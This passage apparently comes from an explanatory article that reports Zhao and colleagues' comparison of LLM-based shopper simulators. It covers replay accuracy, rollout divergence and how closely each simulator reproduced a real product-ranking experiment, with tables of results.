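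| Simulator | Replay: agreement on type of action (F1) | Rollout: divergence in decisions | Rollout: divergence in endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 0.418 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.411 | 0.195 | 0.281 |
| STA | 0.403 | 0.025 | 0.152 |
| SimUSER | 0.141 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

OPTD, Zhao and colleagues' simulator, and Customer-R1 score almost the same in replay, but in rollout Customer-R1's decisions diverge twelve times as much as OPTD's. SimUSER rarely predicts the next action correctly, yet its sessions resemble real ones more closely than Customer-R1's do on both rollout measures. When Zhao and colleagues linked several sessions by the same shopper, OPTD and Customer-R1 were still close in replay (0.346 and 0.342), but the gap in decision divergence was much smaller (0.028 and 0.057).

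These gaps may come partly from a difference in decoding, as well as from feedback from earlier actions, because the simulators decoded greedily in replay but sampled in rollout. Suppose shoppers go back after 70% of product pages and add the item to the cart after 30%. A simulator with those probabilities and one with probabilities of 51% and 49% would both predict going back in replay, but in rollout they would go back at different rates from the first product page onward.

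OPTD's training also suggests that better probabilities matter. A teacher model corrected the text OPTD generated, but every training example started from a recorded page. OPTD was therefore never trained on pages its own earlier actions had led to, yet it did best in rollout.

Zhao and colleagues also used simulated shoppers to repeat a live experiment in which the shop had compared two ways of ranking products. They divided the simulated difference in click-through rate by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

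| Simulator | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, without special training | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| OPTD | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 |

Every ratio is positive, so all eight simulators correctly predicted which product ranking the real shoppers preferred. The simulators' estimates of the effect's size ranged from almost nothing to more than twice the real value. But the experiment involved only one pair of rankings, and guessing would get the order right half the time. The two smallest effects could also easily have had the opposite sign by chance.
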